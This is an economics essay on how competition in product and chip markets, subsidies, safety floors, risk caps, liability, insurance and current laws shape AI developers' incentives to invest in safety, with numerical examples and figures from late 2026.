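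Zhang and Zhang do not model choices about safety. If safety attracted buyers as capability does in their model, a developer close to full capacity would use its reputation for safety mainly to charge more, since it could not serve many more customers.

### Safety that buyers cannot check

Developers gain from investing in a reputation for safety only if buyers can tell which developers deserve one. Suppose a buyer would pay 10 for a safe model and 7 for an unsafe one, and safety costs the developer 1. The developer earns 2 more by being safe if the buyer can see the difference, but otherwise saves 1 by skipping the precautions, whatever the buyer believes. Buyers who expect this will pay only 7, so the safe model is not made, even though its safety is worth 3 to the buyer and costs only 1.

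Even ordinary quality can be hard for customers to check. Artola Velasco and colleagues cite research on providers' incentives to substitute a cheaper model for the one ordered, or to overstate the number of tokens used. Safety is often harder to check than accuracy, because a customer can test accuracy on its own questions but may never encounter a rare failure. If a model fails dangerously once in a million uses, a customer that uses it 10,000 times has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure. Outside testing could help if customers trust the testers and the tests cover the failures that matter.

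There is little direct evidence of how much buyers will pay for safety. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that companies want models that are easy to control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster. Amodei is a seller describing his own customers, and his claim does not show that they would pay to reduce dangers to other people. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company's share prospectus plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. If he is right, Anthropic may doubt that investors expect it to recover those costs.

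### Harm to people outside the market

Even if buyers were fully informed, the price of a model would leave out some harms to people who neither buy nor sell it, such as the patients of a hospital that someone attacks with the model. Buyers decide what to pay based on what the model will do for them, and sellers decide what to charge based on demand and their own costs.

Suppose a precaution costs the developer 2 per customer, saves it 1 in accident costs and spares strangers 5 in harm. Society would gain 4, but the developer would lose 1, and its customers have no selfish reason to cover that loss. Competition does not help, because a rival without the precaution has lower costs. Some buyers may care about strangers, but others, such as fraudsters, will pay more for a model without safeguards. Harm to strangers affects the price only if something, such as a fine, a lawsuit or a boycott,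 turns it into a cost for the developer or its customers. The precaution becomes profitable for the developer once it bears more than 1 of the 5 in harm.

Tsoy compares firms' choices with what is best for firms and customers together, but leaves out harm to customers that fines do not cover. An extension adds that harm. If the preventable harm per unit equals the firm's own preventable accident cost, the two firms in the earlier example choose a safety level 29% below the best one, instead of 6%. The same calculation works for harm to strangers if that harm grows with sales. Harm that safety training cannot prevent has the opposite effect, because safer products cost less to supply, so they sell more and cause more of the remaining harm.

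### Prices and margins in late 2026

Prices for many models fell sharply in the second half of 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the changes, including these prices per million tokens.

| Model line | Summer 2026, input and output | End of September, input and output |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's small model, Luna | $1 and $6 | $0.10 and $0.50 |
| OpenAI's larger model, Sol | $5 and $30 | $2 and $10 |
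| Anthropic's Opus | $5 and $25 | $4 and $20 |
| Anthropic's top model, Fable | $10 and $50 | $10 and $50 |

The largest price cuts were for cheaper models, where buyers have many substitutes. NDTV's *OpenAI Cuts AI Model Prices By Up To 80%* describes pressure from Chinese developers, whose models cost less and nearly match American ones. Anthropic kept Fable's basic prices the same but cut the charge for rereading stored text by 75%. Woolf estimates that this makes coding agents 70–75% cheaper to run. Realtid's *Priskrig mellan ChatGPT och Anthropic*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that by mid-August an index of what customers pay for leading American models had fallen by nearly a quarter in a month.

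Woolf thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were reacting to each other, and both launched cheaper models on 22 September. But their costs were also falling. NDTV reports that OpenAI attributed part of its July price cuts to greater efficiency, and Anthropic said its new Opus needed less computing power. Cheaper tokens do not always reduce customers' bills. Woolf cites data from Vercel, a company that routes customers' requests to AI models, showing that the cost per token had fallen to 43% of its April level while total spending rose. Zhang and Zhang predict this pattern when lower prices lead customers to build systems that use many more tokens.

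Anthropic's profit margins have risen while prices have fallen. In the first half of 2026, it kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. After marketing and payments to sales partners, it kept 66 cents. These figures predate the price cuts, but Anthropic says it made its September cuts "while preserving our margins".

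Much less is left after research and other expenses. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter, nearly $1 billion on revenue of $11.6 billion. Its adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter, according to thezvi.

These margins do not fit the simplest Bertrand model, in which the price falls to the cost of serving customers. They fit better with models that include different products and limited capacity. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as saying that demand exceeds its computing power. However, Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* suggested in July that there might eventually be six or more leading developers instead of two or three, which could cut margins dramatically.

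In Tsoy's model, the effect of a price drop on safety depends on its cause, so falling prices alone are not enough to tell whether developers are spending less on safety. In the two-firm example with β = 1, a third firm would lower the price from 0.614 to 0.567 and reduce each firm's safety level by 8%. If cheaper computing caused the same price drop, each firm would sell more and its safety level would rise by 6%. In late 2026, there were new competitors and costs were falling, but sales were also growing rapidly, which in the model raises the return on safety too.

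A developer with high margins can use the money to make its models more capable or keep it as profit, so high margins are not evidence of safety spending either. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, but the estimate does not separate safety work from capability work.

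## Competition for computing power

Developers compete for chips as well as for customers. Computing power, or compute, was Anthropic's largest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026. It cost $5.6 billion, nearly half of that quarter's revenue, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. A 10% rise in that expense would have cut the company's operating profit by more than half.

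One developer's large order can raise the price of computing power for the others because supply grows slowly. Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, estimates that expanding a chip factory takes about 24 months and building a new data centre takes 18 to 36 months.

### A few large buyers

Suppose a unit of compute is worth 10 to each of n developers, and the price per unit is 2 plus the total number of units bought. If the others buy Y units in total, a developer that buys x units gains x(8 − x − Y). Its best response is to buy 4 − Y/2 units, so purchases are strategic substitutes. In equilibrium each developer buys 8/(n + 1) units.

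| Buyers | Each buys | Price | Gain to each | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 7.33 | 7.1 | 14.2 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 8.67 | 1.8 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 9.92 | 0.006 | 0.6 |

A large buyer limits its purchases because each extra unit raises the price of everything it buys. When there are very many buyers, no single order noticeably moves the price, so buyers keep buying until the price is close to 10. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Pass, 2026) uses the same many-buyer limit for a market in which each participant runs a single chip and takes prices as given.

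Developers fund everything else, including safety, out of the gains in the table. If a safety programme costs each developer 3, both can afford it when there are two developers, but none can when there are five. The money they lack has gone to the chip suppliers. A high chip price also makes safety research more expensive, since many of its experiments run on the same chips.

A developer may also buy compute partly to raise its rivals' costs. Suppose one of two developers can order first. Its best order is 4 units, because its rival then buys only 2 instead of 2.67. The price rises to 8, but the first buyer gains 8 instead of 7.1, while its rival's gain falls to 4.

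The motive is stronger if losing money now makes a rival a weaker competitor later. Suppose the two developers order at the same time, and each values a dollar lost by its rival at 50 cents. Each then buys 3.2 units, the price rises to 8.40 and each gains only 5.1. Both have spent money to weaken the other without getting ahead. This motive would be hard to detect in practice, because a developer that is simply short of compute would also place large orders.

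### When cheaper compute lowers safety

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study what the price of compute does to safety. Each developer in their model buys compute at a given price and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute spent on performance)<sup>β</sup>

safety = A × (compute spent on safety)<sup>α</sup> ÷ performance<sup>θ</sup>

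"Safety" means the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so a safety level of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how quickly each kind of work improves with more compute. A higher θ means that better performance makes a system harder to keep safe.

A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize of 1, but if a disaster occurs, the winner gets no prize and every developer loses d. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins.

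If the developers are identical, cheaper compute lowers safety when θ is greater than α/β. This is because a developer that doubles both kinds of spending multiplies its safety level by 2<sup>α − θβ</sup>. With α = β = 0.5, safety falls by 16% if θ = 1.5 and rises by 19% if θ = 0.5.

Developers can respond by changing how they divide their compute, but in equilibrium they don't change it enough to reverse the result. With two developers, A = 10, B = 1 and d = 1, halving the price of compute from 1 to 0.5 changes the risk of disaster only slightly. If θ = 1.5, the risk rises from 10.9% to 11.6%, even though the developers raise the share they devote to safety from 40% to 44%. If θ = 0.5, the risk falls from 26.9% to 24.5%.

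Nobody knows the value of θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues suggest that it may be low, citing a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues in which helpful and harmless language models improved similarly with size. That study is weak evidence about the much more capable systems of 2026. In the race model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the effect of extra resources depended instead on the number of firms.

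### Subsidising one developer

Jensen and colleagues also consider a subsidiser, such as a government, that can charge each developer a different price. They find that if d is above zero, a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the subsidiser likes. The table continues the example with θ = 1.5. The other developer pays a price of 1 throughout.

| Price paid by the favoured developer | Its chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
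|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10.9% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 11.1% |
| 0.01 | 84% | 8.3% |
| 0.0001 | 95% | 3.7% |

Offering one developer compute at half price slightly raises the risk, because that developer uses much of the extra compute to improve performance. With a 99% discount, the developer is so far ahead that it would gain little from improving performance further, so it spends 82% of its compute on safety.

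In this example, the 99% discount costs the subsidiser about 4.3, more than four times the value of the prize, and reduces the risk by 2.6 percentage points. Other parameter values might make the subsidy cheaper, and a government that expects a disaster to harm millions of people might pay for it even at this cost.

If developers buy chips from the same supply, a subsidy to one also hurts its rival by raising the market price. In the earlier buying example with two developers, subsidizing one by 3 per unit raises the price from 7.33 to 8.33 and cuts the other's gain from 7.1 to 2.8. A subsidy of 8 per unit drives the other out of the market.

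When one developer gets more performance from the same compute, the effect of a subsidy on safety depends on which developer receives it. If θ is high, subsidising the more efficient developer is better than subsidising its rival, because a longer lead relieves the pressure on it to neglect safety. If θ is low, subsidising the less efficient developer is better, because both are willing to invest in safety and a wider gap would push the weaker one to neglect it. In one of the paper's examples, where one developer is twice as productive and the subsidy halves the price, the safest policy at the highest values of θ is to subsidise neither. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the more efficient developer is the better recipient whenever θ is above −1.

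Jensen and colleagues checked these claims numerically at many parameter values but did not prove them. Even if the claims hold, a real subsidiser would need to know θ, each developer's efficiency and which developers could cause a disaster. Subsidising the most cautious developer is not always best. If one developer wrongly thinks safety is very easy, and only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise its rival. But if the developers differ in how much they would lose in a disaster, it is often better to subsidise the one with less to lose, because the one with more to lose will not compromise as much on safety to keep up.

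An outsider would also struggle to check how a developer uses its compute. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic treats its compute as one pool for all purposes and does not disclose how it decides the split among training, research and serving customers.

The subsidy works only if the recipient spends its advantage on safety. In the model, the recipient does so because the prize is fixed, so a developer that is almost certain to win has no use for more performance. Real developers can earn more from a better model even when no rival is close, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their result would not strictly hold in that case.

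A subsidiser could make safety a condition of the discount, which has been suggested as a topic for further research. Suppliers today attach commercial conditions to their support for developers. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, has agreed to take notes from Anthropic in place of some lease payments. The interest rate on the notes rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic misses revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. Terms like these give a developer a reason to sell more, regardless of the effect on safety.

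The public would also have to accept a dominant firm and its market power, and other countries might refuse to. If two governments each halved the price of compute for their own champion, neither champion would gain a lead, and the risk in the example would rise to 11.6%, as it does when compute becomes cheaper for everybody.

### Rents and shortages in late 2026

Rents for leading chips rose steeply in 2026. By late October, Nvidia's H200 cost 160% more to rent than in January, the newer B200 120% more and the older H100 35% more, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour and the B300 at $10.85.

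Demand has spread from the newest chips to older ones. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that the H100's rent rose by 22% in a month to $3.28 in early September, as firms that could not get enough newer chips turned to it. Nvidia's interim chief executive said in November that some customers renewing multi-year rentals of H100-generation chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate (Observer, *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips*, 2026). The buying model predicts such increases when demand grows faster than supply, but these figures do not show how much any one developer's purchases contributed.

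The supply of computing power depends on memory and electricity as well as chips. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, so a shortage of memory limits the number of finished chips. UA.News reports that Anthropic has warned investors about delays in power connections and possible shortages of chips and equipment. In June, the US energy regulator ordered six grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

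Shortages like these make the supply curve steeper, so each extra order raises the price by more. The assumption of one common price can still hold, but it fails if suppliers ration computing power, because what a developer gets then depends on its place in the queue as well as the price it would pay.

### Why developers pay different prices

The assumption of one price already describes the rental market poorly. IntuitionLabs found list prices of $6.88 to $14.24 per chip-hour at the largest cloud companies in September, compared with $1.99 to $6.79 at specialist providers. Some of that gap reflects different chips and services, but even price measures for the same chip differ. In mid-October, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in completed transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*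 (2026).

Prices also depend on the size of the order. In November SpaceX, which rents out chips and also develops the Grok models, reportedly cut its asking price for small, short-term clusters of B200s and B300s from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) reports that analysts at New Street Research think this merely brought small customers closer to the rates that Anthropic and Google already had under private contracts. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that small deployments were getting cheaper while tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk is a seller in this market, but if he is right, prices are rising for developers that train large models and falling for small firms.

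A developer's nationality makes the largest difference to its access to computing power. A rack of Nvidia B300 chips that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China, where US export controls bar its sale, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Nvidia has also reportedly told its cloud partners to provide at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms, which limits how much Chinese developers can get around the controls by renting chips abroad.

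Two developers using the same chip can pay different prices if they signed long-term contracts at different times. Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to data centres through 2045, according to UA.News. IBTimes UK, citing Reuters, reports that in an earlier prospectus Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of which it could not cancel or would owe regardless of use.

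Such contracts protect a developer from rising rents, but the developer must still pay if its sales fall. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Suppose a developer has revenue of 100 and a fixed compute bill of 60. If revenue falls by 20%, the money left for everything else, including safety staff, halves from 40 to 20.

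Some developers also own chips or have investors that supply them with computing power. Google designs its own chips and sells access to them, so each chip it uses itself costs it either the expense of making another or the rent it could have charged. Hindustan Times reports that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power and compete with it. An investor that overcharges a developer reduces the value of its own shares in that developer. According to Rijo, Amazon's agreement allows it to hold at most 12% of Anthropic. If it held that much, each extra dollar it charged Anthropic would reduce the value of its shares by up to 12 cents.

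Nvidia's guarantees could likewise lower the cost of a single project. Observer reports that up to $105 billion of these guarantees cover a campus in Ohio where OpenAI plans to lease space. This is closer to the subsidy to one developer that Jensen and colleagues discuss than to a price that everyone pays.

A developer that sells compute to its rivals can profit when they expand. Anthropic provided nearly a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁* (2026). A rival's order makes a developer poorer in the buying example, but an order from Anthropic makes SpaceX richer. The order still gives SpaceX a reason to use fewer chips for its own models, since it can rent them out instead.

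## Safety standards imposed by law

Developers already affect one another through the markets for products and chips. A legislature can also connect them deliberately, and the effect depends on the kind of rule it writes. It can set a minimum standard, or floor, for each developer separately, cap the industry's total risk, or impose a relative requirement, which ties a developer's duties to its rivals. For example, a relative requirement could oblige a developer to match the safest model on the market, or hold large firms to stricter standards than small ones.

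### How a floor stops undercutting

In the earlier pricing example, a costly safety measure hurt a firm most when its rival did not adopt it, and the rival gained by not adopting it. A legal minimum standard makes it illegal to skip the measure, so a careful firm no longer has to fear that its rival will do so.

A floor can also make a race safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity cannot go above a safety level of 0.3 without being undercut. If the law sets a floor of 0.5 for both teams, the follower cannot go below it, so the leader can go up to 0.8 and still win, and the risk of disaster falls from 70% to 20%. The floor can even affect a leader that already meets it. With enmity of 0.5, the leader would choose 0.6 without the law, but the same floor raises its safety to 0.8.

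Economists first studied minimum quality standards in markets where buyers cannot judge quality. Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*, showed that such a standard can bring good sellers back. Suppose three developers' models are worth 2, 6 and 10 to a buyer and cost 1, 5 and 7 to supply. Buyers cannot tell the models apart, so they pay the average value. With all three on sale, the price is 6, and the best developer leaves because its costs are 7. The average then falls to 4, the middle developer leaves too, and only the worst model remains. A standard that bans the worst model raises the average to 8, which covers the other two developers' costs. Total value minus total cost rises from 1 to 4.

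Leland found that standards are more likely to help when buyers care a lot about quality and when quality is cheap to provide. They do more harm when many buyers would be content with a cheap, low-quality product. He also found that a profession that sets its own standard will often set it too high, because keeping competitors out raises its members' earnings.

Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, assumed instead that buyers can see quality. Two firms choose their quality and then compete on price. Without a standard, one firm chooses a low quality so that the two products compete less directly. A minimum standard forces that firm to raise its quality, which narrows the gap between the products. The higher-quality firm responds by improving its own product, but not by enough to restore the original gap, so price competition increases.

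A standard version of this model assumes that buyers' willingness to pay is spread evenly and that costs rise with the square of quality. In this version, a floor that raises the lower quality by about a quarter leads the better firm to raise its own quality by just under 1%. The better product's price falls by about 4%, and so does the cheaper product's price per unit of quality. Profits fall by 8% for the better firm and 6% for the other. The result depends on how firms compete. Valletti (2000) found in *Minimum Quality Standards Under Cournot Competition* that a mild standard lowers total welfare if firms choose quantities instead of prices. Neither model includes harm to third parties, which can justify a floor even when it leaves buyers and sellers worse off.

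A legal minimum for safety research does not limit how fast labs develop capabilities. In Gan's model, three racing labs start with 5% of their computing power in safety research and 50% in capability research. If a rule forces each lab to put 25% into safety, the labs take computing power away from customers and put the remaining 75% into capability research. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%, but it would fall to 4.1% if the labs also had to follow a common rule on capability research. Better safety techniques also lead the labs to speed up. When each month of safety research produces 25% more knowledge, the risk falls to 66%, instead of the 63% it would reach if the labs kept their old speed. The model leaves revenue from customers out of the labs' payoff, so it makes them too willing to give up customers.

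### Standards for both ends of a supply chain

Many AI products involve two firms. A generalist trains the underlying model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) ask which of the two firms a minimum safety standard should cover.

In the model, the regulator moves first and announces a minimum safety level for the generalist, the specialist or both. The two firms then agree how to split future revenue, which depends on the final product. Next the generalist builds the AI model to some level of safety, and finally the specialist makes it safer. If either firm walks away, both get nothing.

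Suppose a product with safety s earns revenue of s, two firms split that revenue equally, and adding x units of safety costs a firm x². Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25 units, so the product's safety is 0.5 and each firm earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator sets a safety floor of 0.49 for the specialist alone, just below the product's current level of 0.50. The generalist can then choose to contribute nothing, because the law will force the specialist to bring the product up to 0.49 by itself. Safety therefore falls to 0.49. Each company collects half the revenue, 0.245, but the generalist spends nothing, while the specialist spends 0.240 and only just stays in business.

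The fall in safety can be larger. In this example, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 gives the generalist a reason to stop contributing, and the final safety level drops to the legal minimum. A floor of 0.38 would therefore cut safety by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the generalist does better by continuing to contribute than by taking half the revenue from a product that only just meets the minimum.

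Laufer and colleagues analyse a case where safety is the only attribute that matters and costs rise with its square. They prove that some weak floor on the specialist backfires whenever both firms get a share of the revenue. Bargaining over the revenue split does not prevent this. With a floor of 0.49, the split that maximises the firms' joint payoff gives the generalist 88% of the revenue and leaves the specialist with no gain. In a simulated example with three specialists, where performance also matters, a floor on the specialists alone lowers safety in two of the three products.

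A higher floor on the specialist does raise safety, but the generalist contributes only enough to keep the specialist from withdrawing. With a floor of 1 and an equal split, the generalist contributes 0.29 and the specialist contributes 0.71, which again leaves the specialist with no profit.

Adding a floor of 0.5 for the generalist divides the work evenly. Each firm adds 0.5 and earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, which is more than either earned without regulation, and the product is twice as safe. The firms could not have reached this outcome through promises alone. Once the generalist has added 0.5, the specialist would earn 0.3125 by adding 0.25, but only 0.25 by adding 0.5. The specialist would therefore add 0.25, leaving the generalist with 0.125, so the generalist would not invest 0.5 in the first place. The law works as a commitment device that lets each firm rely on a promise the other would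 otherwise break. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some firms publicly call for regulation.

In Tsoy's model, by contrast, a floor on either side never lowers total safety. The models differ in how the generalist is paid. In Laufer and colleagues' model, it receives a fixed share of revenue. Once a floor determines the final level of safety, the generalist's work no longer affects revenue. It only saves the specialist money, and the generalist receives none of those savings. In Tsoy's model, the generalist bargains for part of whatever its work saves the specialist, so a stricter floor makes that work more valuable to the generalist.

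The specialists also behave differently in the two models. In Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated specialist adds a fixed amount to whatever safety it receives, so the generalist's safety work carries through to the product until the law sets a floor. In Tsoy's model, firms aim for a fixed total, so they already make up for a provider's low safety without any law, and a floor gives the provider no new incentive to do less.

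The risk that a safety rule will backfire therefore depends partly on contracts. A developer has a reason to do the safety work itself if it can charge more for a model that makes compliance cheaper, but not if it receives a fixed share of its customers' revenue. Where regulators cannot see the contracts, rules that cover both the developer and the specialist are safer, because the rules that backfire in Laufer and colleagues' examples are weak and aimed mostly at the specialist.

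### A cap on total risk

A cap on total risk is a shared constraint, so each developer's options shrink as the others use up the allowance. A generalised Nash equilibrium is a set of choices that together satisfy such a constraint, where no player can gain by changing only its own choice within the limits set by the others' choices. Rosen (1965) worked out much of the theory in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*.

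Suppose two developers choose how much risk to take, where one unit of risk is a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster each year. The first developer gains 4r − r²/2 from a risk of r, and the second gains 2r − r²/2. Without a law, they take risks of 4 and 2, which maximize their gains. A law then caps their total risk at 3.

The first developer prefers 4, which is more than the whole allowance, so it always wants more than it can get. The second never wants more than 2. Every split that uses up the allowance and gives the first developer between 1 and 3 is therefore an equilibrium.

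| Risk taken by each | Gain to the first | Gain to the second | Joint gain | Value of one more unit to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3.50 | 2.00 | 5.50 | 3.0 and 0 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 4.88 | 1.88 | 6.75 | 2.5 and 0.5 |
| 2.5 and 0.5 | 6.88 | 0.88 | 7.75 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| 3 and 0 | 7.50 | 0 | 7.50 | 1.0 and 2.0 |

The cap alone does not determine which of these splits happens. If the first developer can commit early, it takes all 3 units. If the second can, it takes 2 and leaves 1. A cap with no rule for dividing it can therefore start a new race among developers to claim shares of the permitted risk.

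A common price on risk selects one split. If each unit costs 1.5, each developer takes risk until another unit is worth exactly 1.5 to it, which gives risks of 2.5 and 0.5. This split has the highest joint gain because every unit of risk goes to the developer that values it most. Rosen showed that, under certain conditions, exactly one equilibrium exists in which the shared limit has the same price for every player, and that the same is true if their prices are in some other fixed proportion. For example, if the second developer paid half as much per unit as the first, the prices would be 2 and 1, and so would the risks.

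Tradable permits can produce the common price. If each developer starts with permits for 1.5 units, the first buys a permit for one unit from the second for 1.5, and the trade leaves each 0.5 better off. With only two traders, however, the price may not settle at 1.5. The second developer might refuse to sell to hold back its rival, just as a large buyer of chips may place orders partly to raise other developers' costs.

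A tax of 1.5 per unit of risk has the same effect as the permits if the regulator knows what the developers gain, but the effects differ if the regulator is wrong. Suppose the first developer actually gains 5r − r²/2. Under the tax, it takes a risk of 3.5 and the total rises to 4. Under the permits, the total stays at 3 and the price rises to 2. Weitzman (1974) showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* that a limit on quantity is better when harm rises steeply with the total, and a price is better when the cost of cutting back rises steeply. A limit would therefore be better if a catastrophe becomes likely beyond some threshold.

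Both policies require somebody to measure risk, but nobody can measure a one-in-a-thousand chance that a new AI model causes a disaster the way an inspector can measure the sulphur from a chimney. Adding up the developers' risks is also wrong if the danger comes only from the most advanced AI model, as in Fudenberg and Koh's analysis. A limit on that model's capability would then fit the danger better than a budget for the whole industry.

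### Liability and insurance

Liability puts a price on risk without requiring a regulator to measure it in advance. If a developer must pay 1,500 whenever it causes a disaster, a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster costs it 1.5 on average. Two developers facing this liability would choose risks of 2.5 and 0.5, as they would under the tax.

Taking risks costs a developer less if it cannot pay full damages. If the second developer owns only 500, it can lose no more than that in a disaster, so each unit of risk costs it 0.5. It then takes a risk of 1.5 instead of 0.5, and the total risk rises from 3 to 4. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, and even the richest developer would be judgment-proof in a large enough catastrophe.

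A law that makes developers insure themselves could correct this, because the insurer would have to pay when the developer cannot. If the insurer can see how much risk each developer takes and charges 1.5 per unit, the developers return to 2.5 and 0.5 units. If it charges everyone the same premium regardless of risk, an extra unit costs the developers nothing and they go back to 4 and 2. Economists call this moral hazard, which means that people take less care when somebody else bears the loss.

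*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce risk by more than moral hazard increases it. Insurers can adjust premiums to a firm's risk, make it bear part of each loss, monitor its conduct and refuse to cover firms that ignore safety rules. They sometimes pay for safety research. But Trout cites critics who have documented insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, relied on superficial compliance checks or encouraged firms to hide information.

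Trout, who works at a company that underwrites AI risks, argues that insurance could help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than a developer's customers, because market pressure does little to prevent those. He doubts that it would do so without a law. His preferred mandate would cover only catastrophic risks and would bar developers from using captives, which are insurers owned by the firm they insure. It would also encourage the few leading developers to share one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. Members of a mutual pay one another's claims, so each developer would have a reason to watch how careful the others are.

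Insurance cannot cover the worst disasters. No insurer could pay for one that ruined the world economy, and human extinction would leave nobody to pay claims or receive them. Floors, caps and approvals can still work for these dangers because they take effect before the disaster.

### Requirements that depend on rivals

A law might oblige every developer to match the safest model on the market. This rewards a developer that can make its products safe cheaply. Suppose a new safety measure adds 0.02 to the unit cost of one of the two similar firms in the earlier pricing example, and 0.1 to the other's. If the first firm adopts it alone, its profit falls by 12%. If the law then makes its rival match it, the first firm's profit is 16% higher than before and the rival's is 48% lower. A matching rule gives the more efficient firm a reason to raise the standard even if buyers do not care about safety.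 The firm may also have a reason to choose measures that are expensive for its rival and do little to prevent harm.

A requirement to be at least as safe as the average rival would be much weaker, because developers would all meet it if they chose the same level of safety, even if that level were zero.

Other relative rules demand more of large firms. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies how this difference affects a new company that wants to compete with an incumbent. Each company trains a simple statistical model and decides how much of its data to label for performance and how much for safety. The two goals conflict, so a stricter safety limit lowers performance. The incumbent faces the stricter limit because the public and regulators watch large companies more closely.

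Even unlimited data cannot remove the incumbent's handicap, so an entrant with no safety limit can outperform the incumbent with a finite amount of data. Jagadeesan and colleagues calculate this amount using a rate of improvement estimated for language models. When the incumbent is small, the entrant needs data in proportion to the incumbent's. As the incumbent grows, the amount the entrant needs rises only with the 0.75 power of the incumbent's data, and eventually it stops rising.

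Relaxing the incumbent's limit makes entry harder. Suppose the law lets the incumbent's safety errors rise from 25% to 49% of what they would be if it ignored safety. By the paper's formula, an unregulated entrant then needs about 20 times as much data. If the entrant also has a limit, the data it needs depends on the gap between the two limits. Against an incumbent with unlimited data, halving the gap multiplies the data the entrant needs by about 8, or by 15 or more when the gap is already small. If the limits are equal, no finite amount of data is enough.

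A uniform minimum standard therefore protects incumbents in this model, while a lighter rule for newcomers encourages competition. However, the newcomer competes by being less safe. That may be acceptable when the harm is rude or inaccurate answers, but it is dangerous if a catastrophe depends on the least careful developer, as in Polborn's model, because the exempt firm would then determine the risk for everyone. A law can reduce this danger by basing the exemption on how powerful a firm's models are, so that a small company loses it when it trains a model near the frontier.

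### What the law requires in late 2026

Among these laws, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to setting a safety floor for frontier developers. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The duty to reduce risk is binding, but the Act sets no maximum level of risk, so much depends on the thresholds developers set themselves. The Act's detailed requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring would add a floor for many specialists, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. For now, the Act's rules apply mainly to generalists. In the simulated example by Laufer and colleagues, regulating the generalist alone improved safety slightly in all three products.

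Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents. Each developer writes its own plan, so the state can penalise a company for breaking its plan but not for writing a lax one. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published plans and incident reports, and neither law sets a common level of safety.

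Illinois has a stricter rule for therapy. Since August 2025, it has prohibited companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional. The rule applies to the company that offers the therapy rather than the developer of the underlying model.

In Leland's market, good sellers leave because buyers cannot identify them. Reliable disclosure would solve that problem without banning anything, but it does little for people outside the market, who cannot protect themselves by choosing another product.

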